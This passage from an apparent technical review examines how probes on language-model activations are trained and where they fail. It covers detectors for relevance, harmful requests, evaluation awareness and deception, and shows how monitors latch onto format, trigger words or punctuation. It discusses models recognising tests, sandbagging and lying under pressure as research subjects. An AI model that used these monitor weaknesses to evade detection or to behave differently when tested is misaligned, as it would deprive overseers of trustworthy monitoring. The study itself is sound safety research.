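The most encouraging result for synthetic errors comes from detectors that read text, not activations. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) took reviews of scientific papers and had a language model insert claims that the reviewed paper doesn't support, such as a wrong number or a comparison the paper never made. They then fine-tuned language models to detect the insertions.

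To test the detectors on real errors, they collected 1,161 reviews from a different conference and found 20 unsupported claims that the human reviewers had made. The largest detector, Qwen3-32B, caught all 20 with a false-positive rate of 22.1%, although it had been trained only on inserted errors. Catching every positive at that rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.779 on the same data, which is clearly better than chance. With only 20 cases, however, a detector that catches about 83% of such errors in the long run could also have caught all 20.

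The false alarms would be a problem in practice. If the rate applies to whole reviews and each error is in a different review, the detector flagged about 250 sound reviews along with the 20 faulty ones, so roughly one flag in fourteen was correct. On inserted errors, a version of the detector trained on the other conference's reviews had 0.96 precision and 0.85 recall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 4% if half the reviews contained errors. Authentic reviews seem to contain harmless passages that resemble inserted errors. Lin and colleagues inspected flagged reviews by hand and found that some merely quoted exaggerated claims from the paper under review.

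They also tested whether the detectors had learned patterns specific to the model that inserted the errors. Detectors trained on insertions by Qwen3-32B did nearly as well on insertions by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Lin and colleagues also varied the training errors by generating them from a hierarchy of 265 error concepts. Both the transfer across models and the variety of errors make it more plausible that the detectors learned something about unsupported claims in general.

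This is good evidence that synthetic errors can train a detector for authentic ones, but weaker evidence about linear probes. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal computation to suit the task, whereas a linear probe can only reweight activations the model already computes. The authentic errors were also human reviewers' mistakes, so the experiment does not show whether the detectors would catch errors that a language model makes when it writes a review.

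## Irrelevant negatives: does the probe read relevance to the prompt?

Unlike a damaged sentence or a false statement, which is flawed on its own, an irrelevant negative can be a good text paired with the wrong prompt. Detecting it should require comparing the text with the prompt, but whether it does depends on where the text comes from.

Researchers can create irrelevant negatives by pairing each question with the answer to another question, random text from another source, or text on the same topic that doesn't answer the question. For "How long does Mercury take to circle the Sun?", these might be "Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high", a line from a film review, and "Mercury is the smallest planet in the Solar System".

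### What swapping removes

The ideal score from the earlier derivation shows how these choices differ. Let $q$ be a question, $t$ its topic and $a$ the text paired with it. In the positives, $a$ follows the distribution of answers to that question, $p(a \mid q)$. If the negatives pair the same questions with text from some distribution $r(a)$, the score splits into three parts:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid q)}{r(a)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{r(a)} + \log\frac{p(a\mid t)}{p(a)} + \log\frac{p(a\mid q)}{p(a\mid t)}$$

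The first part depends only on the text and measures whether it looks like the answers in this dataset. The second measures whether the text fits the topic, and the third measures whether it fits this question better than other questions on the same topic.

When the negatives are random text from another source, the score contains all three parts. The first may well be the easiest to detect, since a probe could recognise film reviews by their style without using the question. Swapping answers between questions makes $r(a)$ equal to $p(a)$, so the first part disappears. Swapping only between questions on the same topic replaces $r(a)$ with $p(a \mid t)$ and leaves just the third part.

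Each answer has to appear as often in the swapped pairs as in the positives, or the answer alone could help a probe separate the two classes. Villuri and colleagues' ant task met this condition. Some swapped answers will be correct by chance. For example, "88 days" answers both the question about Mercury's orbit and "How long is a year on Mercury?" Such pairs need to be removed or relabelled.

Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a relevance probe also has to use a token that can attend to both texts in full, such as the last token of the answer or of any instructions that follow it.

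Another advantage of well-made swapped negatives is that a linear probe on the summed token vectors before the first layer gives them the same average score as true pairs. Each word contributes a fixed amount to that probe's score, so the total is a score for the question plus a score for the answer, and swapping doesn't change the average of either. If a linear probe on activations after the first layer separates swapped pairs from true ones well, the model's layers must have combined information from the two texts. Goel and colleagues' planted arithmetic errors lacked this advantage, since a probe on averaged tokens could already detect them before the first layer.

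### An early parallel from word vectors

A similar problem came up in research on word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2015) represented a pair of words by the difference between their vectors and trained classifiers to recognise relations such as part and whole. When the test pairs were mixed with an equal number of random ones, the classifiers accepted many random pairs in which a word was merely of the right type. One accepted "turn" and "took" as a verb and its past tense.

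To correct this, they added two kinds of negatives to the training data: pairs in reverse order, and pairs whose second word came from another pair with the same relation (swapped negatives). The table gives precision (the share of accepted pairs that had the relation) and recall (the share of pairs with the relation that the classifier accepted).

| Relation | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
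|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole and part (airplane, cockpit) | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Collective noun (army, ants) | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Past tense (know, knew) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Prefix "re" (vote, revote) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Adding the negatives greatly improved the classifier for parts and wholes, but the classifier for collective nouns began to reject some correct pairs. It had previously accepted pairs because they included an animal. With the added negatives, it still accepted "herd" and "horses" but rejected "run" and "salmon", which is also correct. Vylomova and colleagues added both kinds of negatives together, so their results don't show how much the swapped pairs contributed.

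The classifiers in this experiment were nonlinear, as they had to be for the swapped pairs. Even if a linear classifier is given the difference between the two word vectors, its score is the sum of one number for each word, and swapping doesn't change the average of either number. A probe on a language model can be linear because the model has already made the comparison.

### Comparing kinds of negatives

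Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared swapped and random text directly, but by fine-tuning models rather than training probes. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on negatives. They then answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the largest difference in log-likelihood between the two copies, which estimates the log-ratio above.

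The copy trained on correct answers scored 66% by itself. Subtracting a copy trained on wrong options for the same questions raised this to 81%. Training the second copy on text from an unrelated benchmark, such as "is playing the piano", still gave about 70%, and more plausible negatives generally helped more. The unrelated text may have helped because the second copy learned how probable an answer is regardless of the question, so subtracting its score removed a preference for common phrases. The comparison favours the wrong options, though, because the test used the same kind of wrong answers.

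Developers of search systems have long faced this choice. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a model trained with random negatives learns to separate broad topics but not to make finer distinctions. A common alternative is to use passages that BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, ranks highly but that aren't labelled as the answer. These force the model to use more than shared words, though it can eventually learn the quirks of BM25 itself. The closer a negative is to the question, the more likely it is to be mislabelled. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) notes that highly ranked passages without a label may be relevant.

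A text can also share a question's words but not its topic. *DIVER* (2025) uses a language model to write such negatives, for instance a text on the Wars of the Roses for the question "How to grow roses". For the question about Mercury, a similar negative would be a sentence about mercury in thermometers. A probe that classifies it as relevant is probably relying on shared words.

### Relevance in a model's activations

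Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, trained linear probes on pairs of search queries and passages that people had judged for relevance. They prompted six chat models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, with each pair and instructions to rate the passage, and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They fitted one logistic regression per layer, with a penalty on large weights, and kept all the passages for a query together in either the training or the test data.

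One collection, TREC DL20, has 54 queries and 11,386 judged pairs, graded from 0 to 3. Grade 1 means the passage is related to the query but doesn't answer it. Bernardelle and colleagues tried two grade cutoffs for separating positives from negatives and measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Positives | Negatives | Kappa across the six models |
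|---|---|---|
| Grades 1, 2 and 3 | Grade 0 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Grades 2 and 3 | Grades 0 and 1 | 0.24–0.32 |

Even the higher kappas are modest. A kappa of 0.35 in the first row means about 72% accuracy if the probe accepts as many passages as the human judges did, and rejecting every passage would give 68%.

Agreement fell in all six models when the related non-answers moved to the negatives. That would be expected if the probes detected topic more easily than answers, but the positives also changed, and so did their share of the examples, which affects kappa. The existing labels would allow a cleaner experiment that keeps grades 2 and 3 as the positives and trains one probe against grade 0 and another against grade 1.

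The probes were weakest in the early layers and usually best in the middle-to-late or late layers. To test whether they worked across languages, Bernardelle and colleagues took 250 queries in each of seven languages from a second collection, MIRACL, with one relevant and one non-relevant passage per query. Probes worked best in the language they were trained on. In other languages they still detected relevance to some extent, and again did best in the later half of the model.

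### Do these negatives rule out word overlap?

The non-relevant passages in MIRACL are much closer to their queries than random text would be. To build the collection, Zhang, Thakur and colleagues (2022, *Making a MIRACL*) combined the rankings of BM25 and two neural search models for each query and had native speakers judge the top ten passages. A non-relevant passage was therefore usually selected because it resembled the query in words or meaning, and then a person judged that it didn't answer the query. The human judgments also reduce the risk that some negatives actually contain an answer.

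That doesn't guarantee that relevant and non-relevant passages share equally many words with the query. The relevant ones could share more. They could also share fewer, because in five of the seven languages some candidates came from a search for passages similar to a known answer, and these could be relevant without resembling the query. Counting shared words in the 3,500 pairs would show whether they differ, but Bernardelle and colleagues compare their probes with the models' own ratings, not with a word-overlap score.

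They argue indirectly that transfer between languages doesn't rely on superficial overlap, because if it did, it should peak in much earlier layers. But each test pair has its query and passage in the same language, so a probe for shared words could also transfer from English to Telugu. And a late peak at the last token may depend more on when information reaches that token than on what kind of information it is.

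Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) provide evidence on that timing in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*. They used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the six models. For each of 100 queries, they took a relevant passage and a non-relevant one from BM25's top 100, and cut both to the same length. They then copied activations from the run with the relevant passage into the run with the non-relevant one and measured how far the model's answer moved from "no" to "yes".

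In the early layers, copying activations had the strongest effect over the passage, because copying the earliest activations there nearly restores its words. In the middle layers, the effect was strongest over the instructions. From layer 15 of 32 onwards, it faded over both the passage and the instructions and grew at the last token. A probe on the last token would therefore do best in the later layers whether it detected relevance or only the number of shared words.

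Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model needs particular attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention step. When they replaced the outputs of the 20 most influential heads at the query tokens with average values, the F1 score of the model's relevance judgements fell from 0.91 to 0.81. Doing the same to 80 random heads made no difference. Replacing the outputs of the 20 most influential heads at the last token lowered F1 to 0.55, but at least one of those heads mainly promotes the words "yes" and "no", so removing them could disrupt the answer to any yes-or-no question. The result for the query heads is better evidence that the model compares the two texts, though it doesn't show what the comparison is based on.

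The instructions also matter for the probes. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same content under different instructions. They found that the last-token activations differed increasingly with depth and shifted towards the structure of the requested task. Bernardelle and colleagues instructed their models to judge relevance and, for MIRACL, to reject passages that are on topic but don't answer the query. Their probes may therefore have partly detected the verdict the model was about to give, and might work less well on ordinary conversations.

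The probes sometimes agreed with human judges better than the model's own ratings did. For Aya-Expanse-8B, kappa was 0.38 for the probe and 0.24 for the ratings when grades 1 to 3 counted as relevant. But that model gave the top grade to 37% of the passages it rated, compared with 5.7% for the human judges. A probe trained on human labels learns a better threshold, so it could agree with the judges more often even if it used the same information as the ratings.

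### Support from a context is a different relation

A text can also fail to fit its context by claiming something the context doesn't support. Suppose a passage gives Mercury's orbital period as 88 days and its diameter as 4,879 kilometres, and the question is how long Mercury takes to orbit the Sun. The passage supports "Mercury is 4,879 kilometres across", but that sentence doesn't answer the question. "Mercury circles the Sun in 225 days" answers the question but contradicts the passage. A probe for relevance should accept the second sentence and reject the first, and a probe for support should do the opposite.

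In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect whether an article supports a sentence. They took news articles with summaries and had a GPT-4.1 model replace one sentence of each summary, either with a sentence that stayed strictly within the article or with one that seemed relevant but added an invented detail. Both kinds of sentence are on topic, so topic alone does little to distinguish them. They then ran Gemma-2-9B on the article and the sentence, and the probe used the model's activation at the final full stop.

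The probe's F1 score was 0.99 on one news collection and 0.97 on the other, about 15 points above a classifier based on how many of the sentence's word sequences were missing from the article. The probe also kept nearly all its accuracy when trained on one collection and tested on the other, whereas the word-sequence classifier fell from 0.78 to 0.42 in one direction. The probe therefore probably detected more than exact word matches.

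The results were weaker on ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning. In one type of story, a character who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 and the word-sequence classifier 0.66. If half of the endings are contradictions, labelling every ending a contradiction would score 0.67. Further training of Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings raised the probe's score to 0.89, but if some of those endings were also in the test set, the score could be higher partly because the model had already been trained on them.

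O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors may differ from natural ones. Their results also suggest a more specific problem. A supported sentence restates part of the article and an invented detail doesn't, so the probe may have learned to detect restatement as well as support. When they ran the probe on a million stretches of ordinary text, the ones it rated as best supported consistently repeated themselves. When they added the probe's direction to a smaller model's activations, 86% of its summaries contained unsupported claims and fewer than 5% were repetitive. With the direction reversed, 35% contained unsupported claims and 84% were repetitive. The word-sequence classifier can't rule out that the probe detects restatement, because the classifier misses anything phrased differently.

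### What a relevance probe should pass

The earlier two-feature example used one number for relevance. Suppose instead that a model computes three numbers for each text, one for whether the text is on the question's topic, one for whether it shares many words with the question, and one for whether it answers the question. Each is around 1 for yes and 0 for no, with equal and uncorrelated noise. The positives are answers such as "Mercury circles the Sun in 88 days", with mean $(1,1,1)$.

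Swapped answers have mean $(0,0,0)$, so the difference-of-means probe weights all three numbers equally. Non-answers on the same topic that share few words with the question, such as "The smallest planet has almost no atmosphere", have mean $(1,0,0)$ and give weights of $(0,1,1)$. Only same-topic non-answers that also share the question's words, with mean $(1,1,0)$, make the probe use the third number alone. The table shows the scores with each threshold halfway between the class means.

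| Text | Topic, words, answer | Trained against swapped answers | Trained against same-topic text, few shared words | Trained against same-topic text, many shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury circles the Sun in 88 days. | (1, 1, 1) | 3, accepts | 2, accepts | 1, accepts |
| Mercury circles the Sun on an oval path. | (1, 1, 0) | 2, accepts | 1, on the threshold | 0, rejects |
| The innermost planet's year is 88 Earth days. | (1, 0, 1) | 2, accepts | 1, on the threshold | 1, accepts |
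| Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. | (0, 0, 0) | 0, rejects | 0, rejects | 0, rejects |

All three probes reject the sentence about boiling water, so a test on unrelated text would not tell them apart, but the examples in the second and third rows do. A relevance probe should reject non-answers on the same topic, including those that repeat the question's words, and accept answers that share few words with the question. When tested on separating these two groups, the first two probes have an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that relied mainly on shared words would score lower.

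A shuffled answer such as "Days the in Mercury 88 circles Sun" has no obviously correct classification. The three probes are trained only on intact texts, so none learns to penalise damaged text, and each probe's output depends on whether the activations still represent the shuffled words as an answer. Someone searching badly scanned documents would want the probe to accept this text, while someone filtering a chatbot's replies would want it rejected. The probe's builder should decide this before training and put damaged answers among the positives or the negatives accordingly.

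## Unmatched negatives in safety monitors

Developers would like to use probes to detect problems such as harmful requests, signs that a model has recognised a test, and answers meant to deceive. Researchers have often trained these monitors on positives from one collection of texts and negatives from another, for example harmful requests and everyday instructions. The two collections also differ in phrasing, topic and punctuation, so a probe could learn to detect any of these instead of harmfulness. The probes for planted instructions, for example, picked up on position in the conversation.

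### Harmful requests against ordinary instructions

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes for harmful requests. (This is not the team that trained grammar probes on damaged sentences.) The researchers trained each classifier on a collection of harmful prompts and a collection of ordinary instructions or questions, using the last layer's activation at the last token. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections was above 98% for every model and pair of collections.

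The results were very different on new collections. Probes for seven models were trained on everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection and on one of two harmful collections. They flagged at most 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and at most 43.4% of those in AdvBench, and some flagged almost none. On Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, the probes were right 79 to 95% of the time, so they mostly failed by classifying harmful prompts as harmless.

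These figures are accuracies at a single threshold, but a badly placed threshold can't explain all of the failure. A Gemma-3-27B probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions collection flagged none of HarmBench and about 10% of Dolly. Any threshold low enough to catch even one HarmBench prompt would still flag at least that share of Dolly. In six of the seven models, the ForbiddenQuestions probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. These probes may have partly learned to separate questions from instructions, which wouldn't help on AdvBench, where the harmful prompts are also instructions.

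To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the prompt's structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harmfulness should classify the new prompt as harmless. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the negatives.

| Model | Harmful collection | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites after paraphrasing |
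|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

With two more harmful collections and with Dolly as the negatives, accuracy on the harmless rewrites ranged from 8 to 37%, so the probes wrongly flagged 63 to 92% of them.

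Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is instruction phrasing, the way requests in the harmful collections are worded. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, the probes classified most of them correctly. The second is trigger words. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences also reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the original collections.

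The evidence for trigger words is fairly direct, but the paraphrasing test is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was prompted to write the rewrites with harmless words that look or sound like the harmful ones, and the prompt gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some rewrites were probably strange enough to stand out from ordinary instructions, and paraphrasing would have removed the strangeness along with the phrasing. A probe that classified nearly everything unfamiliar as harmless would also do well on harmless paraphrases. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts in the same way would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm without the original phrasing.

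### What a high false-alarm rate leaves open

A probe can flag nearly all the harmless rewrites even though its scores contain information about harm. Suppose harmful content raises one number in the activation by 1, and the style of the harmful collection raises another by 2, each with uncorrelated noise of standard deviation 0.25. A difference-of-means probe trained on harmful prompts in that style and ordinary prompts has weights of $(1, 2)$. Harmful prompts score 5 on average and ordinary ones 0, so the threshold halfway between them is 2.5. Harmless rewrites keep the style and score 4 on average, so the probe flags about 99.6% of them. But its AUROC for ranking harmful prompts above harmless rewrites is 0.90.

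Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC for the rewrites, so their results don't show how well the probes ranked harmful prompts above the rewrites. They conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. That conclusion goes too far, because none of their probes had negatives that included harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful ones, so training didn't push any of the probes to give less weight to style.

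Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right 96.5 to 100% of the time. They take this to mean that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But the prompts came from four of the original collections, where counting words also identifies harmful prompts well. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

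### Harder negatives at test time

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion from similar training data. He fitted directions to 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts in twelve models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Every AdvBench prompt originally ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so final punctuation alone separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. He removed this shortcut by stripping the final punctuation from all the prompts before fitting the directions.

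Wang and colleagues mention no such step, and a full stop would be especially easy to detect for a probe that reads the last token. Final punctuation can't explain all their results, because HarmBench prompts have none and the probes trained on them also flagged most of the harmless rewrites.

Llorente-Saguer's best direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982. It also worked on harmful collections absent from training, and did slightly better against the harmless XSTest prompts than against Alpaca:

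| Harmful prompts from | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

This doesn't contradict the 40 to 80% false-alarm rate on XSTest, because a probe can rank prompts well and still have a badly placed threshold. The models, layers and ways of reading the activations also differed.

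The XSTest control makes trigger words an unlikely explanation for the high AUROC, but it doesn't rule out instruction phrasing. The harmful prompts from AdvBench are direct instructions, whereas the harmless ones from XSTest include questions, such as the one about a Python process, and were written by different people. XSTest also has harmful prompts that use the same alarming words as its harmless ones, but Llorente-Saguer didn't use them. He compared his directions with perplexity, which measures how improbable a prompt is under the model, and found that it had an AUROC below 0.78. He doesn't report a classifier based on words.

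One experiment tested whether the probes simply detect that the model is about to refuse. Four of the twelve models were versions that other developers had altered to remove refusals, and the probes' AUROC on these was within 0.003 of their AUROC on the unaltered versions. So the probes probably don't depend on the mechanism behind refusals.

The direction still depended on how the activations were read. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction based on the last token with one based on the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on activations read the other way. The fitting method affected the detection rate at a strict threshold more than it affected AUROC. At a 1% false-alarm rate, his best direction caught 79.7% of the harmful prompts and the difference of means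 caught 70.6%, although their mean AUROCs differed by only 0.007.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used both halves of XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" He divided the prompts into eight groups, each with harmless and harmful prompts that share the same alarming words. He trained the probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth, so they could not succeed just by memorizing which words were alarming.

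For a second test, he trained the probes on all of XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench. That dataset contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged harmless, and 655 that it judged toxic.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
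| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

On XSTest, the probes clearly beat the text-only classifier, so they relied on more than alarming words. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the confidence intervals overlapped for Llama-3.1-8B. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions, so testing only against Alpaca would have hidden almost all of the false-alarm problem.

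Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The training negatives are a likely reason. A question about killing a Python process has an alarming verb but an innocent topic, while every OR-Bench prompt touches on a sensitive topic. The probes learned from XSTest's harmless prompts that some alarming words are innocent, but they may not have learned enough about innocent questions on sensitive topics. Because the OR-Bench labels come from a moderation process, they may also contain mistakes, which would make the probes look worse.

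Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two later models built from the same base model. The direction between the class means had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. But on the four later models trained on another model's reasoning, the probes flagged 38 to 68% of harmless OR-Bench prompts.

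### Recognising a test, or recognising its format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave better during tests than in real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with difference-of-means probes trained on six sets of contrasting examples.

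One training set contrasts real users' requests with textbook problems about what other people believe. The probe that generalised best was trained on a simpler set of 203 questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" Each question appears in a positive and a negative example, which differ only in whether the answer is yes or no. Nguyen and colleagues tried all 80 layers for each training set and kept the layer with the best AUROC on a separate task with testing and deployment prompts.

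On that task, the probes' AUROC at their best layers ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, and the yes-or-no probe scored 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so neither explains the result. But a probe trained on questions about whether a factual statement is true scored 0.795, although those questions have nothing to do with testing. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layers using the same task on which they report these scores, which favours all the probes. An AUROC near 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a direction specific to evaluation.

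Nguyen and colleagues then applied the yes-or-no probe to prompts from four tests of deceptive behaviour. It classified 37% of one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the other three. If the probe is right, models may recognise many safety tests as artificial. But they noticed that the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. It also classified some everyday requests as tests, such as a request to find the least common values in a list of numbers.

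In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from context by building prompts for all four combinations of the two. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from standard academic benchmarks, and the deployment prompts in casual format were users' opening messages from the chat collection ShareGPT. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, she had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite some of the users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For evaluation prompts in casual format, she used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

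A single-contrast probe trains only on the benchmark questions and the users' original messages, which differ in both format and context. Paired training uses all four groups, so each label includes both formats. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Intended context | Single-contrast training | Paired training |
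|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The single-contrast probe's classifications followed format almost perfectly. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the users' messages, so length was not the main reason. The probe still classified nearly all the users' messages as deployment when they were rewritten in academic language with the same layout, so tone was not the main reason either. The pattern was the same at every layer she tested.

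A multiple-choice question with four options is more likely to come from a test than from someone asking for help, so a model could reasonably treat the format as evidence of a test. The single-contrast probe was wrong about where the rewritten messages came from, but their text may contain few clues to that origin, so whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Either way, the probe is of little use for finding out whether a model recognises a test in an unfamiliar format.

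*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes paired training as recovering a genuine context signal, but the paired probe could instead succeed by recognising where the prompts came from. Within benchmark format, the evaluation prompts are original benchmark questions and the deployment prompts are DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. Within casual format, the evaluation prompts are lines from MuTual and the deployment prompts are ShareGPT messages. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the results don't rule out this explanation.

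The MuTual result makes this more plausible. The opening line of a dialogue need not contain any sign of a test, yet the paired probe classified every such line as evaluation. Devbunova acknowledges that these lines only approximate a casual test. Both of her probes also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although these collections exist to test models. Paired training prevented the probe from relying on format alone, but showing that it learned to detect evaluation would require all four combinations from new sources.

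*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the study with the weak last-token probe on Nemotron, uses more carefully matched training prompts. It has 16 pairs of prompts with the same task and similar style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt sounds like a request for help and the other refers explicitly to a benchmark or test. The probe is therefore unlikely to learn format as a shortcut in training, though it could still learn to detect explicit mentions of testing. The evaluation data are less well matched, since they include school mathematics problems and ordinary users' chats, so format could still affect how well the probe separates them.

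### Deception probes and the instructions behind them

One common method for training deception probes is to tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive person, then supply the same factual statement as its answer in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations over the answer which instruction came before it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced these instruction-pair probes in 2025.

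The two sides are closely matched in content, but the choice of instructions strongly affects how well the probe performs. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the answer tokens that the probe reads. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

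Natarajan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But the facts have a small effect because each one appears under both instructions, so it largely cancels from the difference between the class means. The remaining difference comes from changing the instruction, and could reflect intent, the role the model is playing, or the wording of the instruction itself. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote 57 instruction pairs, including seven control pairs about behaviour that isn't deceptive, but took the facts from 12 fairly simple sets.

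The probe built from the standard pair of honest and deceptive persons performed very unevenly across ten collections of deceptive and honest answers. Its mean AUROC was 0.689, but individual results ranged from 0.984 on a set where a game explicitly calls for lying to 0.374 on a set where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it can otherwise state correctly. On that last set, the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

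In one example, Natarajan and colleagues told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to answers that don't fit the role. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which would be false alarms in a monitor.

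More specific instructions helped. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, evasion and bluffing. Choosing the best pair for each collection raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, and the result of 0.374 rose to 0.697 with instructions about lying under pressure. These figures are optimistic because they chose and tested the pairs on the same data. They also repeatedly chose the best pair on one half of a collection and tested it on the other half, where it was again the best 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice.

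Choosing the pair in advance was harder. On newly generated test sets, one for each kind of deception, the probe meant for that kind ranked among the best three in 8 of 16 cases. Random rankings of the 16 probes would give about three such cases, so the instructions steer the probe towards the intended kind of deception, but not reliably. A single pair chosen for all ten collections scored only 0.721 on average.

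Probes trained directly on nine of the ten collections reached at least 0.993 on held-out answers from the same collection. The activations could contain nearly perfect information about each kind of deception, or each collection could have its own shortcuts, in which case the scores would not carry over to another collection.

An informal replication from August 2026 suggests that probes trained on one collection of examples often don't work on another. It used three collections from the original work on instruction-pair probes: role-playing, insider trading, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The replication trained new probes on these collections themselves, in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When probes were tested on the same collection they were trained on, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. The mean was 0.468 over 30 tests on a different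 collection.

That average includes five tests in which probes trained on role-playing were applied to sandbagging and usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273. Without those five tests, the mean is still only about 0.52. Reversing the probes' rankings would raise the five results to between 0.73 and 0.84, but anyone using the probes would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to do this.

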